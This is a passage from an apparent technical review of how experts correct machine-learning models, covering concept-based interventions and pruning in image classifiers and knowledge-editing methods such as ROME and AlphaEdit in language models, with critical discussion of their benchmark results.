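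Experts played a larger part in *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a study of breast ultrasound. Two specialists with eight and nine years' experience independently described each image in one of the study's public datasets using six standard features, such as the lesion's margin and orientation. A third, with 16 years' experience, settled their disagreements. The information they worked from did not reveal the diagnosis or the model's predictions, so their labels avoid the circularity of some of the knee x-ray labels. But a program still entered the corrections, trying every combination of one to five features, so the specialists did not have to find mistakes themselves.

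Lai and colleagues separated the harm that corrections do (the average increase in the model's error, counting only cases that got worse) from the gain they bring (the average decrease, counting only cases that improved). Error after correction equals the original error plus the harm minus the gain. The researchers then compared two ways of training a model to accept corrections, one for average performance across the possible corrections and one for the worst case. The main result was that, starting from the same uncorrected predictions, worst-case training reduced the harm in all 21 comparisons but reduced the gain by more, so the corrected predictions were worse. If a model's predictions never changed in response to corrections, the harm would be zero. A trial with real users that counted only the answers clinicians made worse would therefore favour models that hardly respond to corrections.

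Some researchers have asked clinicians to judge individual concepts. In the reader study for *RadPRISM* (2026), a system trained on radiology reports, readers marked each predicted concept as correct or incorrect. These ratings show where readers and the model disagree. They could also supply the rates used in the break-even formula if someone established whether the reader or the model was right in each case. They don't show what the model's diagnosis would have been after a correction.

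Other systems give clinicians simpler controls than sliders. *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (Huy, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares parts of an x-ray with stored examples of each concept. A doctor can reject a concept, which sets all its scores to zero, or draw boxes around areas that the system should use or ignore. In the paper's example, a doctor rejects "enlarged heart" and directs the system away from what it took for fluid and towards an opacity in the lung, and the diagnosis changes from pulmonary oedema to tuberculosis. Doctors can only reject whole concepts, not set their values, because Huy and colleagues think that setting a value for every stored example would be too much work. A doctor who notices a finding that the system missed must therefore draw a box around it.

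Evidence that clinicians benefit from such controls remains scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found six studies that tested concept-based explanations with clinicians. In the largest, 46 participants at six hospitals rated explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality as useful in 75% of cases, but these ratings don't show whether the explanations improved diagnosis. One study used interactive concepts to read prostate MRI scans. It reported good results for understanding, trust and how accurately radiologists scored suspicious areas, but it had only seven participants.

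## Removing a misleading concept from the model for good

Correcting one case does not change the model's rule. A classifier that uses the background to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds will misclassify a duck in a field even if it identifies every concept correctly, and it will misclassify the next duck in a field too.

A lasting correction changes the rule the model uses to make predictions. The expert reads the list of concepts the model has learned to use and marks those that shouldn't matter. A program then sets the weights of the marked concepts to zero, a step called pruning, and may also retrain the model.

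### "Right for the right reasons"

This kind of correction predates CBMs. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for pneumonia patients that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. The pattern did exist in the hospital's records, but only because patients with asthma had received better care. A hospital that relied on the model would have given low priority to people in serious danger.

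Their remedy lets a person mark the parts of an input that should be irrelevant. Apart from a standard term that keeps the weights small, training then minimises

(error in the answer) + λ × (sensitivity to the marked parts),

where sensitivity is the squared rate at which the model's log-probabilities change as the marked parts change. In one test, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in a corner. The shade of the square gave away the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% when there were no squares. Penalising sensitivity to the squares restored the higher figure. Ross and colleagues chose a penalty over deleting the marked parts because people's marks may be imprecise.

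Marking regions of a picture doesn't help when the misleading feature is part of the right object. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) generated scenes in which one class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was grey in every training picture but could be any colour in the test pictures. Showing an ordinary network which objects to use barely changed its test accuracy (from 70.3% to 70.8%), because a mask over the cube can't separate its shape from its colour. Another model described each object by its attributes, so a simulated user could give feedback on colour and shape directly. Giving this model the true class rules raised its accuracy from 81.7% to 91.3%.

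They also tried a single rule for all classes, never to use the colour grey. Accuracy on the class with the grey cubes rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy across all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. The classes had equal numbers of test pictures, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen by about 13 points on average. Results varied widely between training runs, but the rule seems to have had a substantial side effect, even though it was true for every class.

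### Thirty people prune a classifier

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) made this kind of correction simple enough to test with people. A post-hoc CBM starts with a trained image network. For each concept, the developers find a matching direction in the network's internal numbers. The model scores a picture along each direction and computes the answer as a weighted sum of the scores.

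In their first test, the researchers knew which concept was misleading. For example, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures of tables had no dogs. The researchers set the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table" and did the same in nine similar cases. This raised average accuracy on the affected class from 65.6% to 68.6%. Pruning a concept this way also lowers the total weight behind the class, which puts it at a disadvantage against the others. When the researchers scaled up the remaining weights to compensate, accuracy reached 75.0%. Fine-tuning, or training the model further on pictures from the new setting, reached 85.9%.

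Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers took part in the user study. Each edited models for nine scenarios without knowing what was wrong with the training images. Participants saw the affected class and the ten concepts that counted most in its favour, then chose which to remove. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds.

| How the model was edited | Accuracy on the affected class |
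|---|---|
| No edit | 62.0% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% |
| Pruning by people | 71.9% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% |

Random and greedy pruning each removed as many concepts as the person had removed. The greedy program used test pictures to find the removals that helped most, so it had information that people lacked. People still achieved over 80% of its gain and nearly half the gain from fine-tuning. All 30 people improved accuracy on average, but only eight improved it in every scenario.

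Accuracy on the other classes hardly fell. Averaged over the study's nine scenarios, accuracy across all five classes rose from 80.3% to 82.2%, about what one would expect if only the affected class had changed. Fine-tuning left overall accuracy at 79.9%, so losses on the other classes offset its large gain on the affected one.

These results are encouraging, but the task was easy in two ways. Anyone can see that a cat has nothing to do with whether an object is a keyboard, whereas a dermatologist may have to decide whether a faint colour is a sign of disease or an effect of the camera. The screen also showed people which class to look at, but in practice someone would first have to notice that the model was failing on that class.

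### A path around the concepts

When a concept list is too short for accurate predictions, Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a residual path, a second weighted sum that goes directly from the network's internal numbers to the answer. Pruning "dog" from the concept list doesn't change this path, so information about dogs can still influence the answer. In the test with known misleading concepts, pruning and rescaling raised accuracy by 5.8 points with the residual path and 9.3 points without it.

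In the user study, however, the gains were almost the same (9.4 and 9.9 points), possibly because these models used a different set of concepts, drawn from a large database of everyday knowledge. If that set covered the task better, the residual path had less to add and may have picked up less about the misleading objects. A developer has to test the whole model to know whether a removal has worked, because the concept weights look identical with and without the residual path.

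### Retraining so that the shortcut doesn't return

Pruning can't teach a model to use clues that it had ignored, so Enouen and Galhotra follow removal with a retraining method called CBDebug, which has four steps:

1. **Label.** The program runs every training picture through the original model and records its scores for the removed concepts, such as "beach" and "forest". Nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
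2. **Reweight.** The program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the class labels, so that the removed concepts no longer predict them. It trains a small classifier to distinguish real pairings of scores and labels from shuffled ones. If p is the estimated probability that a picture's pairing came from the shuffled copy, the picture gets the weight p / (1 − p). Pictures that go against the shortcut get high weights.
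3. **Augment.** Pictures with low weights fit the shortcut. The program adds images of removed concepts to some of them and keeps the class label. For example, it might blend bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.
4. **Retrain.** The model trains again on the altered pictures, and those with higher weights count for more.

In the bird dataset, reweighting based on one participant's feedback weakened the background shortcut without eliminating it. The training pictures include 1,057 waterbirds on water and only 56 on land. These two groups received average weights of 0.6 and 7.1, which lowered the share of waterbirds on water from 95% to about 61% by weight. The share of landbirds on water rose from 5% to about 12%. The two shares would be equal if the background no longer predicted the class.

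Six computer science graduate students gave feedback on two types of model. PIP-Net has 100 to 200 visual concepts, which it displays as patches cut from training pictures. The post-hoc CBM has 10 to 30 concepts expressed in words. In separate tests, GPT-3.5, now an old language model, replaced the students. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of class and misleading feature where it performs worst, such as waterbirds on land.

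| Model and task | Feedback from | Before removal | Removal alone | Ordinary retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | Students | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Students | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | Students | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | Students | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
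| Post-hoc CBM, birds | GPT-3.5 | 25.8% | 2.5% | 38.0% | 58.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs | GPT-3.5 | 84.5% | 79.6% | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Post-hoc CBM, hair colour | GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 6.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and made the post-hoc CBM worse every time. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc CBM, with its short list of concepts, depended on a few dominant shortcuts and had little else to use. Pruning the same kind of model helped in the earlier user study, but those users removed concepts from one class at a time, while the students removed them from the whole model.

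Ordinary retraining often brought the shortcut back. A bird model retrained on the same pictures without the concepts "beach", "harbor" and "lake" began to rely on "water". The same problem limits faster methods such as the one in *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which estimates the model that retraining without a concept would produce. An accurate estimate would reproduce the new shortcut too.

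CBDebug had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods in the table, but its results for the post-hoc CBM on birds were unstable, with a standard deviation of 16 points when students gave the feedback. The version without augmentation did better there, reaching 55.6% with the students' feedback and 61.9% with GPT-3.5's, but it did worse for PIP-Net on birds (74.2%). On hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose sharply, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The retrained model's five main concepts for dark hair also still included "granite" and "house", which a reviewer would presumably remove. A second round of feedback might have helped, but each session had only one round.

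GPT-3.5's feedback led to better results than the students' on birds and slightly worse results on cats and dogs. Given the variation between runs, neither difference is strong evidence about which feedback was better. The only medical test, on skin lesions, used feedback from GPT-3.5 alone. CBDebug raised the AUC from 0.39 to 0.58, but chance is 0.5, so the corrected model was still of little use.

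### When people disagree about what is misleading

Two students reviewed each trained model. Their choices about image patches matched 97.9% of the time for birds and 82.4% for cats and dogs, but their choices about concepts in words matched only 51.4% and 44.8% of the time.

Enouen and Galhotra don't define how they measured agreement, so it is unclear how bad 50% is. If it is the share of concepts on which both students made the same decision, 50% is about what two people would get by tossing coins. If it is the overlap between their lists of removed concepts, 50% is less alarming. Either way, the figure comes from only three pairs of people per task.

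The instructions may explain some of the difference. For image patches, students marked concepts that didn't focus on the right object, which they could check by looking. For words, they marked concepts that seemed "irrelevant or non-causal", which depends on how they think the task works. One cat model relied on "mouse", which a student might see as a toy in the picture, a computer accessory or a reasonable association with cats. Experts might agree more often because they share an understanding of the task, but the study included no ornithologists.

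People may also struggle to tell what a model is relying on. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants tried to identify which features an image classifier used. Those who saw concept-based explanations were right 31.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. By contrast, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) argues that people can recognise a wrong reason more easily than a right one, because most of a picture is usually irrelevant. This argument applies better to image patches than to words.

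Enouen and Galhotra point out that retraining worked well on average despite the disagreement. This is reassuring about the method, but it doesn't show whose list was right. If two experts remove different concepts, the hospital gets two different models, and one will score higher on a test set only if the set includes cases on which they differ.

### When someone removes a valid concept

None of the user studies tested this directly. The closest evidence is the random pruning in the post-hoc CBM study, which lowered average accuracy on the affected class by 1.6 points. The effect varied widely between classes. Accuracy on keyboards fell from 52.0% to 41.2%, while accuracy on cars rose from 62.0% to 65.1%, presumably because random pruning sometimes removed a misleading concept.

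An experiment by Ross and colleagues suggests that a model may recover from losing a valid concept if it has a good substitute and enough data to learn it. They made small images that a model could classify by either of two equally valid rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. Penalising use of the corners lowered accuracy when there were few training examples, but with enough examples the model learned the other rule. When they blocked both rules, the model did no better than guessing.

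CBDebug could make such a mistake worse. If a student marked "duck-like body" as misleading, the program would give extra weight to waterbirds that don't look like ducks and to landbirds that do, and might blend images of the concept into other pictures without changing their labels. This would train the model to ignore a good clue, whereas pruning only removes the clue. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains but did not measure by how much.

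A concept can also be misleading for one class and essential for another. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) gives the example of hurdles, a misleading feature related to stripes. Suppressing the hurdle feature in every picture could also suppress the stripes that distinguish zebras from horses. The paper instead suppresses a feature only under certain conditions, such as when the model predicts a particular class and the misleading feature is present. CBDebug can't make this distinction because it treats a removed concept as irrelevant to the whole task.

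An expert who picks the right concept may still remove more than she intended. Many methods remove a concept by suppressing a direction in the network's internal numbers, but several concepts can share parts of the same direction. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that suppressing an unwanted artefact significantly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such methods can leave the unwanted concept in place while removing useful features, and in the worst case reduce the classifier to guessing. Correction is most needed when the misleading correlation is strong, but *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) reports that the problem grows with the strength of that correlation. The paper proposes a method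 to avoid the problem.

### Weighting concepts as a pathologist does

An expert may want a concept to have more or less influence without removing it. In *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pang, Ke and colleagues (2024) had a pathologist look at 50 images and rate the importance of 11 features for recognising five types of white blood cell as high, middle or low. Granule colour, for example, is important for recognising eosinophils, which have red granules, but cell shape is not.

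During training, the program sets one concept at a time to zero and measures Δ, the change in the predicted probability of a cell type. It adds a penalty of |1 − Δ| for concepts with a high rating and |Δ| for those with a low rating. This trains the model to change its answer when an important concept is missing, but not when an unimportant one is.

On images from the same source as the training data, the models scored above 99% with or without the pathologist's ratings. (The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the cell types.) The ratings made more difference on images from two other sources, which used different stains and equipment. All six models that Pang and colleagues tested improved on both, by an average of about 3 points on the first and 5 on the second, although many of the individual gains were within the margin of error. They also tried random ratings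 with one of the models. These raised its score by 1 point on the first source and lowered it by nearly 2 on the second, while the pathologist's ratings raised it by about 4 on each, so the content of her ratings seems to have mattered.

This is rare evidence that a clinician's knowledge of concepts can improve a model on unfamiliar images. But it comes from one pathologist, so we can't tell whether another pathologist's ratings would have worked as well. In a parallel test on skin images, the researchers took the ratings from a published paper's discussion.

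The penalty could also make later corrections riskier. It pushes the model towards changing its answer completely whenever a single important concept is missing, so a pathologist who mistakenly marked such a concept as absent would be more likely to make a correct answer wrong. Pang and colleagues did not test interventions.

### Passing the correction to a black-box model

Many models in use have no concept layer to prune. *Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents CBM-HNMU, a method intended to correct these "black boxes" through a temporary CBM. The method first finds classes that the black box often confuses and trains a small CBM to imitate the black box's predictions for them. It then identifies concepts that pushed the CBM towards wrong answers or away from right ones, and sets their weights to zero. Finally, it trains the black box to match the corrected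 CBM on the confused classes and its own earlier predictions on the rest.

Accuracy rose in every reported test, by between 0.17 and 2.64 percentage points. But removing random concepts also raised accuracy, by an average of 0.30 points across six comparisons, compared with 0.72 for removing the selected concepts. So roughly 40% of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right concepts. Some of that portion may have come from the final step, which trained the black box on validation images absent from its original training data.

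This method involves no experts, since the program selects concepts by their effect on errors. Thirty paid volunteers without special expertise later rated the selected concepts, and their ratings suggested that people would find the same cues confusing. In one example, a model had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, and the program traced the error to the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". Removing that concept helped the black box identify the flower correctly. A botanist could have pointed out that neither plant has a spadix, the fleshy spike found in arum lilies, so the concept's name can't describe what the model was detecting.

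## Editing what a language model has stored

An expert who finds that a language model is wrong about a drug usually has no concept to prune, but can try to change the stored fact. Researchers have developed many methods for this since 2022. In most of their tests, though, a dataset supplies a single fact and its replacement, which is often deliberately false. Nobody has to notice the mistake or work out the right answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about experts who correct concepts.

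### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues' method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), first finds where the model retrieves a fact. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately.

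To see which part matters, the researchers give the model "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times:

1. In the first run, they record all the internal numbers.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", and the model will probably lose the answer "Seattle".
3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state from the first run, then measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

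Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts contributed much more to this recovery than attention did, so ROME edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer.

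The method treats that part as a lookup table. The layer turns the subject's name into a "key", k, and a matrix of weights W turns the key into a "value", v = Wk, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key, k\*, by averaging the layer's keys for 50 short random texts that end with "Space Needle". It then searches for a new value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

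The final step changes the weights:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ / (u · k\*), where u = C⁻¹k\*.

C summarises the keys that the layer produces for ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the table now returns the new value. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (u · k) / (u · k\*).

If the second factor is 0, the other fact doesn't change. If the factor is 0.6, its value receives 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle. Using C reduces this spillover by steering the update away from directions that many keys share, but can't eliminate it.

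Other facts about the same subject are especially at risk. In "The Space Needle was built in", the model computes the key before it reads "was built in", so it retrieves the new value again. Only the penalty in the search for v\* helps keep the date from changing. The edit also works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" would need a separate edit.

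The tracing step may not find the best place to edit. Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best roughly where tracing pointed, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where tracing points and where edits work best. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

### Fine-tuning and the first laboratory tests

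An alternative is to fine-tune the model on the new statement. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer, but its objective has no term that protects other facts. A constrained version limits how far each weight can move. Meng and colleagues compared both methods with ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for this. They also asked the models about similar subjects for which the old answer was still correct.

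| Method (GPT-2 XL) | New answer preferred | Preferred when reworded | Similar subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning spread the new answer to subjects it didn't apply to, and constrained fine-tuning often failed when the wording changed. ROME avoided both problems. But the test was lenient, because an edit passed if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if the model never produced the new answer in a reply.

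### How the tests inflated the scores

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing can correct mistakes that models actually make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used question sets. They edited in the right answer to one failed question at a time, then asked that question again under ordinary conditions. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under earlier protocols.

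Scores varied widely around that average. Two methods that add memory modules to the network, GRACE and WISE, scored 1.2% and 21.6%. The four that change the model's weights averaged 52%, with fine-tuning at 61.1% and ROME at 58.5%. Harder questions explain little of the gap between these scores and the older results. When Yang and colleagues applied their stricter test to two established benchmarks, average scores fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on one and from 96.5% to 55.7% on the other.

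A large part of the inflation came from a procedure called teacher forcing. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Under teacher forcing, the test program replaces the model's own earlier words with the correct ones, giving it "Wilhelm", then "Wilhelm Conrad", and asking only for the next word each time. A model that would have begun with "Albert" can still get credit for "Röntgen". The older tests also gave partial credit. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each of three words right after the correct earlier words, it will score 80% on average on these tests. If it has to write the whole name itself, it will get all three words right only 0.8³ = 51% of the time.

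Yang and colleagues measured this and three other differences on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. The scores fell as the test became more realistic. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Test conditions | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instructions come with the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
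| The model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

MEMIT extends ROME to many edits at once by spreading them over several layers. For every method except GRACE, the biggest drop came in the last row. The laboratory test cut the reply off at the length of the right answer, which hid anything that followed. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the right name. Some of these replies would still have helped a reader, so the last row may slightly understate how well the edits worked, but a medical answer that starts well and then contradicts itself is hardly a successful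 correction.

In practice, corrections also accumulate. After 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate across methods and models was about 9%, and ROME's was 0.1%. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but the models it edited kept only 0.4% to 20.4% of their answers to unrelated questions, depending on the model. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 edits in five batches, success on the first batch fell sharply as they applied later ones. A hospital that corrected its model every week could lose last month's corrections without anyone reversing them.

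### Keeping corrections outside the model

A correction can instead be kept in an external store. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared editing methods with a simple system of this kind, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. SCR stores every correction as text, looks for one relevant to the user's question, and adds it to the prompt if it finds one.

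The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the edits in one dataset, with the model writing its own answers throughout. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME that restricts each change to directions that should leave a chosen set of existing facts unchanged. "Consequences" covers other names for the subject, reversed questions and conclusions that follow from the new fact.

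| Method | Edited fact | Reworded question | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| GRACE | 60.3% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 3.3% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

The scores for unrelated questions are low throughout because even the unedited model got few of them right. The clearest difference is in the last column, where a model edited with AlphaEdit could rarely use the new answer for anything else, while a model with the correction in its prompt could often work out what followed from it. GRACE, which also uses a kind of external memory, failed on almost every reworded question. It stores internal numbers instead of text and applies them only when a new input is very close to a stored one.

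Edited facts held up even less well in a model trained to reason at length. He and colleagues edited one such model to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. Its reply began with "Dagobert?", continued with "Wait, no", and settled on Clovis I. The edit changed the first word of the reply but not the reasoning that followed. The edit was false, so some resistance to it might have been welcome, but the model's final answer was also false.

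Retrieval can also fail by finding the wrong correction. In *MedREK*, Xia, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier retrieval method that, when asked which drug interacts with clofedanol, returned the stored entry for camostat. The two questions are almost identical except for the drug's name, and medicine has many such pairs. In larger batches, 51% of the stored entries had at least one close neighbour in the numerical space where the search took place. To address this, Xia and colleagues encode questions and stored entries with the same small network, trained to match them more precisely, and they report better results than with earlier methods. Still, people can inspect this sort of error, because they can read, correct or delete each stored entry separately.

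### Medical exam questions

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built MedEditBench to test editing on medical knowledge. They collected multiple-choice questions from professional exams and kept those a given model answered wrongly as the errors to correct. Another language model then used the textbook explanations to write two more sets of questions. One set tested the same facts in unfamiliar clinical scenarios and contained only questions the original model got wrong. The other covered different topics and contained only questions it got right. Before any edit, the original model therefore scored 0% on the exam questions and the new scenarios, and 100% on the different topics.

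Most methods corrected fewer than half of the errors when they were given only the bare answer to edit in. AlphaEdit had one of the best overall results. After it was applied to LLaMA-8B on the larger question set, the model answered 43.9% of the edited questions and 31.2% of the new scenarios correctly, and kept 86.7% of its previously correct answers.

The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A score of 31.2% on new scenarios is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned anything it could transfer. Some results were no better than guessing even on the edited questions. On LLaMA-3B, ROME scored 25.7%, MEMIT 25.0% and LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, 14.4%.

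The starting scores of 0% and 100% are also misleading, because the researchers selected the questions based on the model's answers. The final test shuffled the options and asked for reasoning first, so even an unedited model would have changed some of its answers. With GRACE, Qwen-7B scored 23%, 32% and 69% on the three sets, whichever text the researchers edited in. GRACE's edits may never have taken effect, which would fit its failures elsewhere. If so, these are roughly the scores an unedited Qwen-7B would get on the final test.

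On the same model, AlphaEdit scored 51% on the edited questions, 42% on new scenarios and 64% on questions the model had previously answered correctly. Compared with the assumed baseline scores, these are gains of 28 and 10 points and a loss of 5. ROME scored 50%, 19% and 56%, a similar gain on the edited questions but a loss of 13 points on each of the other two sets. The baseline is a guess, and testing an unedited model would have provided the actual scores.

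### Editing in the reasons

Chen and colleagues then changed what they edited in. They gave the model the question, the right answer and a textbook passage, had it write a step-by-step rationale, and used that rationale as the new text for the editing method to store. They also tried the textbook passage alone. These are AlphaEdit's results on LLaMA-8B:

| Text edited in | Edited questions | New scenarios | Previously right answers kept |
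|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| Textbook passage | 54.7% | 33.5% | 79.5% |
| Model's own rationale | 58.4% | 36.6% | 78.9% |

Rationales raised scores by an average of 7.7 percentage points on LLaMA-8B, 11.3 on LLaMA-3B and 6.3 on Qwen-7B across the three tests and six editing methods. These averages are approximate because the full results list the same figures for two methods on both LLaMA models, apparently by mistake. The table suggests that the gains were larger on the edited questions than on new scenarios, and that with AlphaEdit, rationales made some previously right answers wrong.

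This is probably because editing in only the answer leaves the model's old reasoning in place. In one case, the researchers edited in "Gold" as the right answer where the model had favoured "Amalgam". The edited model still produced its old arguments for amalgam and so contradicted itself. A rationale gives the model new arguments that lead to the new answer.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. AlphaEdit's bare-answer edits worked 62.3% of the time when LLaMA-8B had to give only its final answer, but only 43.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Reasoning undid some of the corrections, as it did in the Dagobert example. When the model gave only its final answer, rationales did not improve AlphaEdit's overall results (50.5% on average over the three tests, against 50.7% with bare answers).

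This is the closest the editing research comes to correction through concepts. The textbook passage or rationale describes the features that justify the answer, much as a dermatologist points to a smooth border. But the model wrote the rationale after seeing the right answer, and no clinician corrected a step in it.

### What a hundred medical edits do to the rest

Chen and colleagues also applied up to 100 edits in succession, and performance on the edited questions declined in all three models. LoRA's scores fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits, while AlphaEdit's held up best. Edits with rationales lasted better than those with bare answers or textbook passages.

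The researchers used MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects, to look for damage elsewhere. After 100 AlphaEdit edits meant to improve the models' medical knowledge, accuracy on MMLU's medical questions fell by 9.5 points for LLaMA-8B, 9.3 for LLaMA-3B and 28.3 for Qwen-7B. The two LLaMA models lost only about 3 points on the other subjects.

A test of general abilities would not have revealed this damage. LLaMA-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed after the same number of AlphaEdit edits (77.9% before, 76.5% after), and Qwen-7B's rose slightly. After 50 MEMIT edits, by contrast, both LLaMA models scored zero in mathematics and on a test of general knowledge, and their replies included strings of random punctuation.

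### Ripple effects

Correcting one fact in a language model can change its answers about related facts. Researchers call these changes ripple effects, whether or not they are wanted. Suppose a model treats warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, as safe in pregnancy, and a doctor corrects it. The model should also change its answer about a pregnant patient taking Coumadin, a brand name for warfarin. It should still answer that vitamin K reverses the drug's effect.

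RippleEdits, a benchmark that Cohen and colleagues published in 2024, tests for both kinds. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five editing methods on it with GPT-J, an older open model. On average, the edits updated 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed, but the edited models also lost 64.7% of the facts that GPT-J had previously answered correctly and should have kept. In the warfarin example, the correction would probably update the answer about Coumadin but would probably also make the one about vitamin K wrong.

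In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues also gave every method the related facts to edit. Even with these, AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 scored 60.5% on logical consequences, 43.2% on questions that required further reasoning, and 41.4% on one of two measures of preserving other facts. Their own method, JNO, scored 72.1%, 58.2% and 63.8% on the same measures. JNO computes the new values for all the related facts together, makes smaller changes when their keys are close to those of facts that should be preserved, and rejects an edit when the computed values don't produce the intended answers. It rejected about 4% of requests on LLaMA3, and its success rate on the edited facts themselves was 96.2%, compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit.

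Someone still has to list the related facts. Huang and colleagues used a program, and 92.5% of the lists they checked in a sample from RippleEdits had no errors or conflicts. In medicine, an expert would probably have to review such lists, which is much more work than correcting one answer.

Other RippleEdits scores look very different. In 100 single edits reported in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit got only 21.0% of the logical consequences right but preserved 100% of the facts on one test. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical consequences as the hardest part of the benchmark, because the model has to combine the new fact with what it already knows. Another reason not to compare these figures is that the benchmark's original protocol scores only successful edits, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out. In that paper's tests, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits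 succeeded, depending on the method and model. A method that fails on the hard edits can therefore score well on the easy ones that remain.

Edits can also disturb facts that have no logical connection to the edited one. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that an edit to one fact changes the model's output for another more when the model represents the two similarly. They measured similarity by taking the model's internal numbers for each fact at one layer and computing the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Across 1,000 pairs of facts for each of three models, the rank correlations between similarity and change in output ran from 0.70 to 0.92, as the formula for ROME's spillover would suggest. The correlations may be inflated because the researchers chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects, and a change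 in output doesn't always make an answer wrong. Computing the similarity requires no edit, so a developer could use it to choose which facts to check after an edit.

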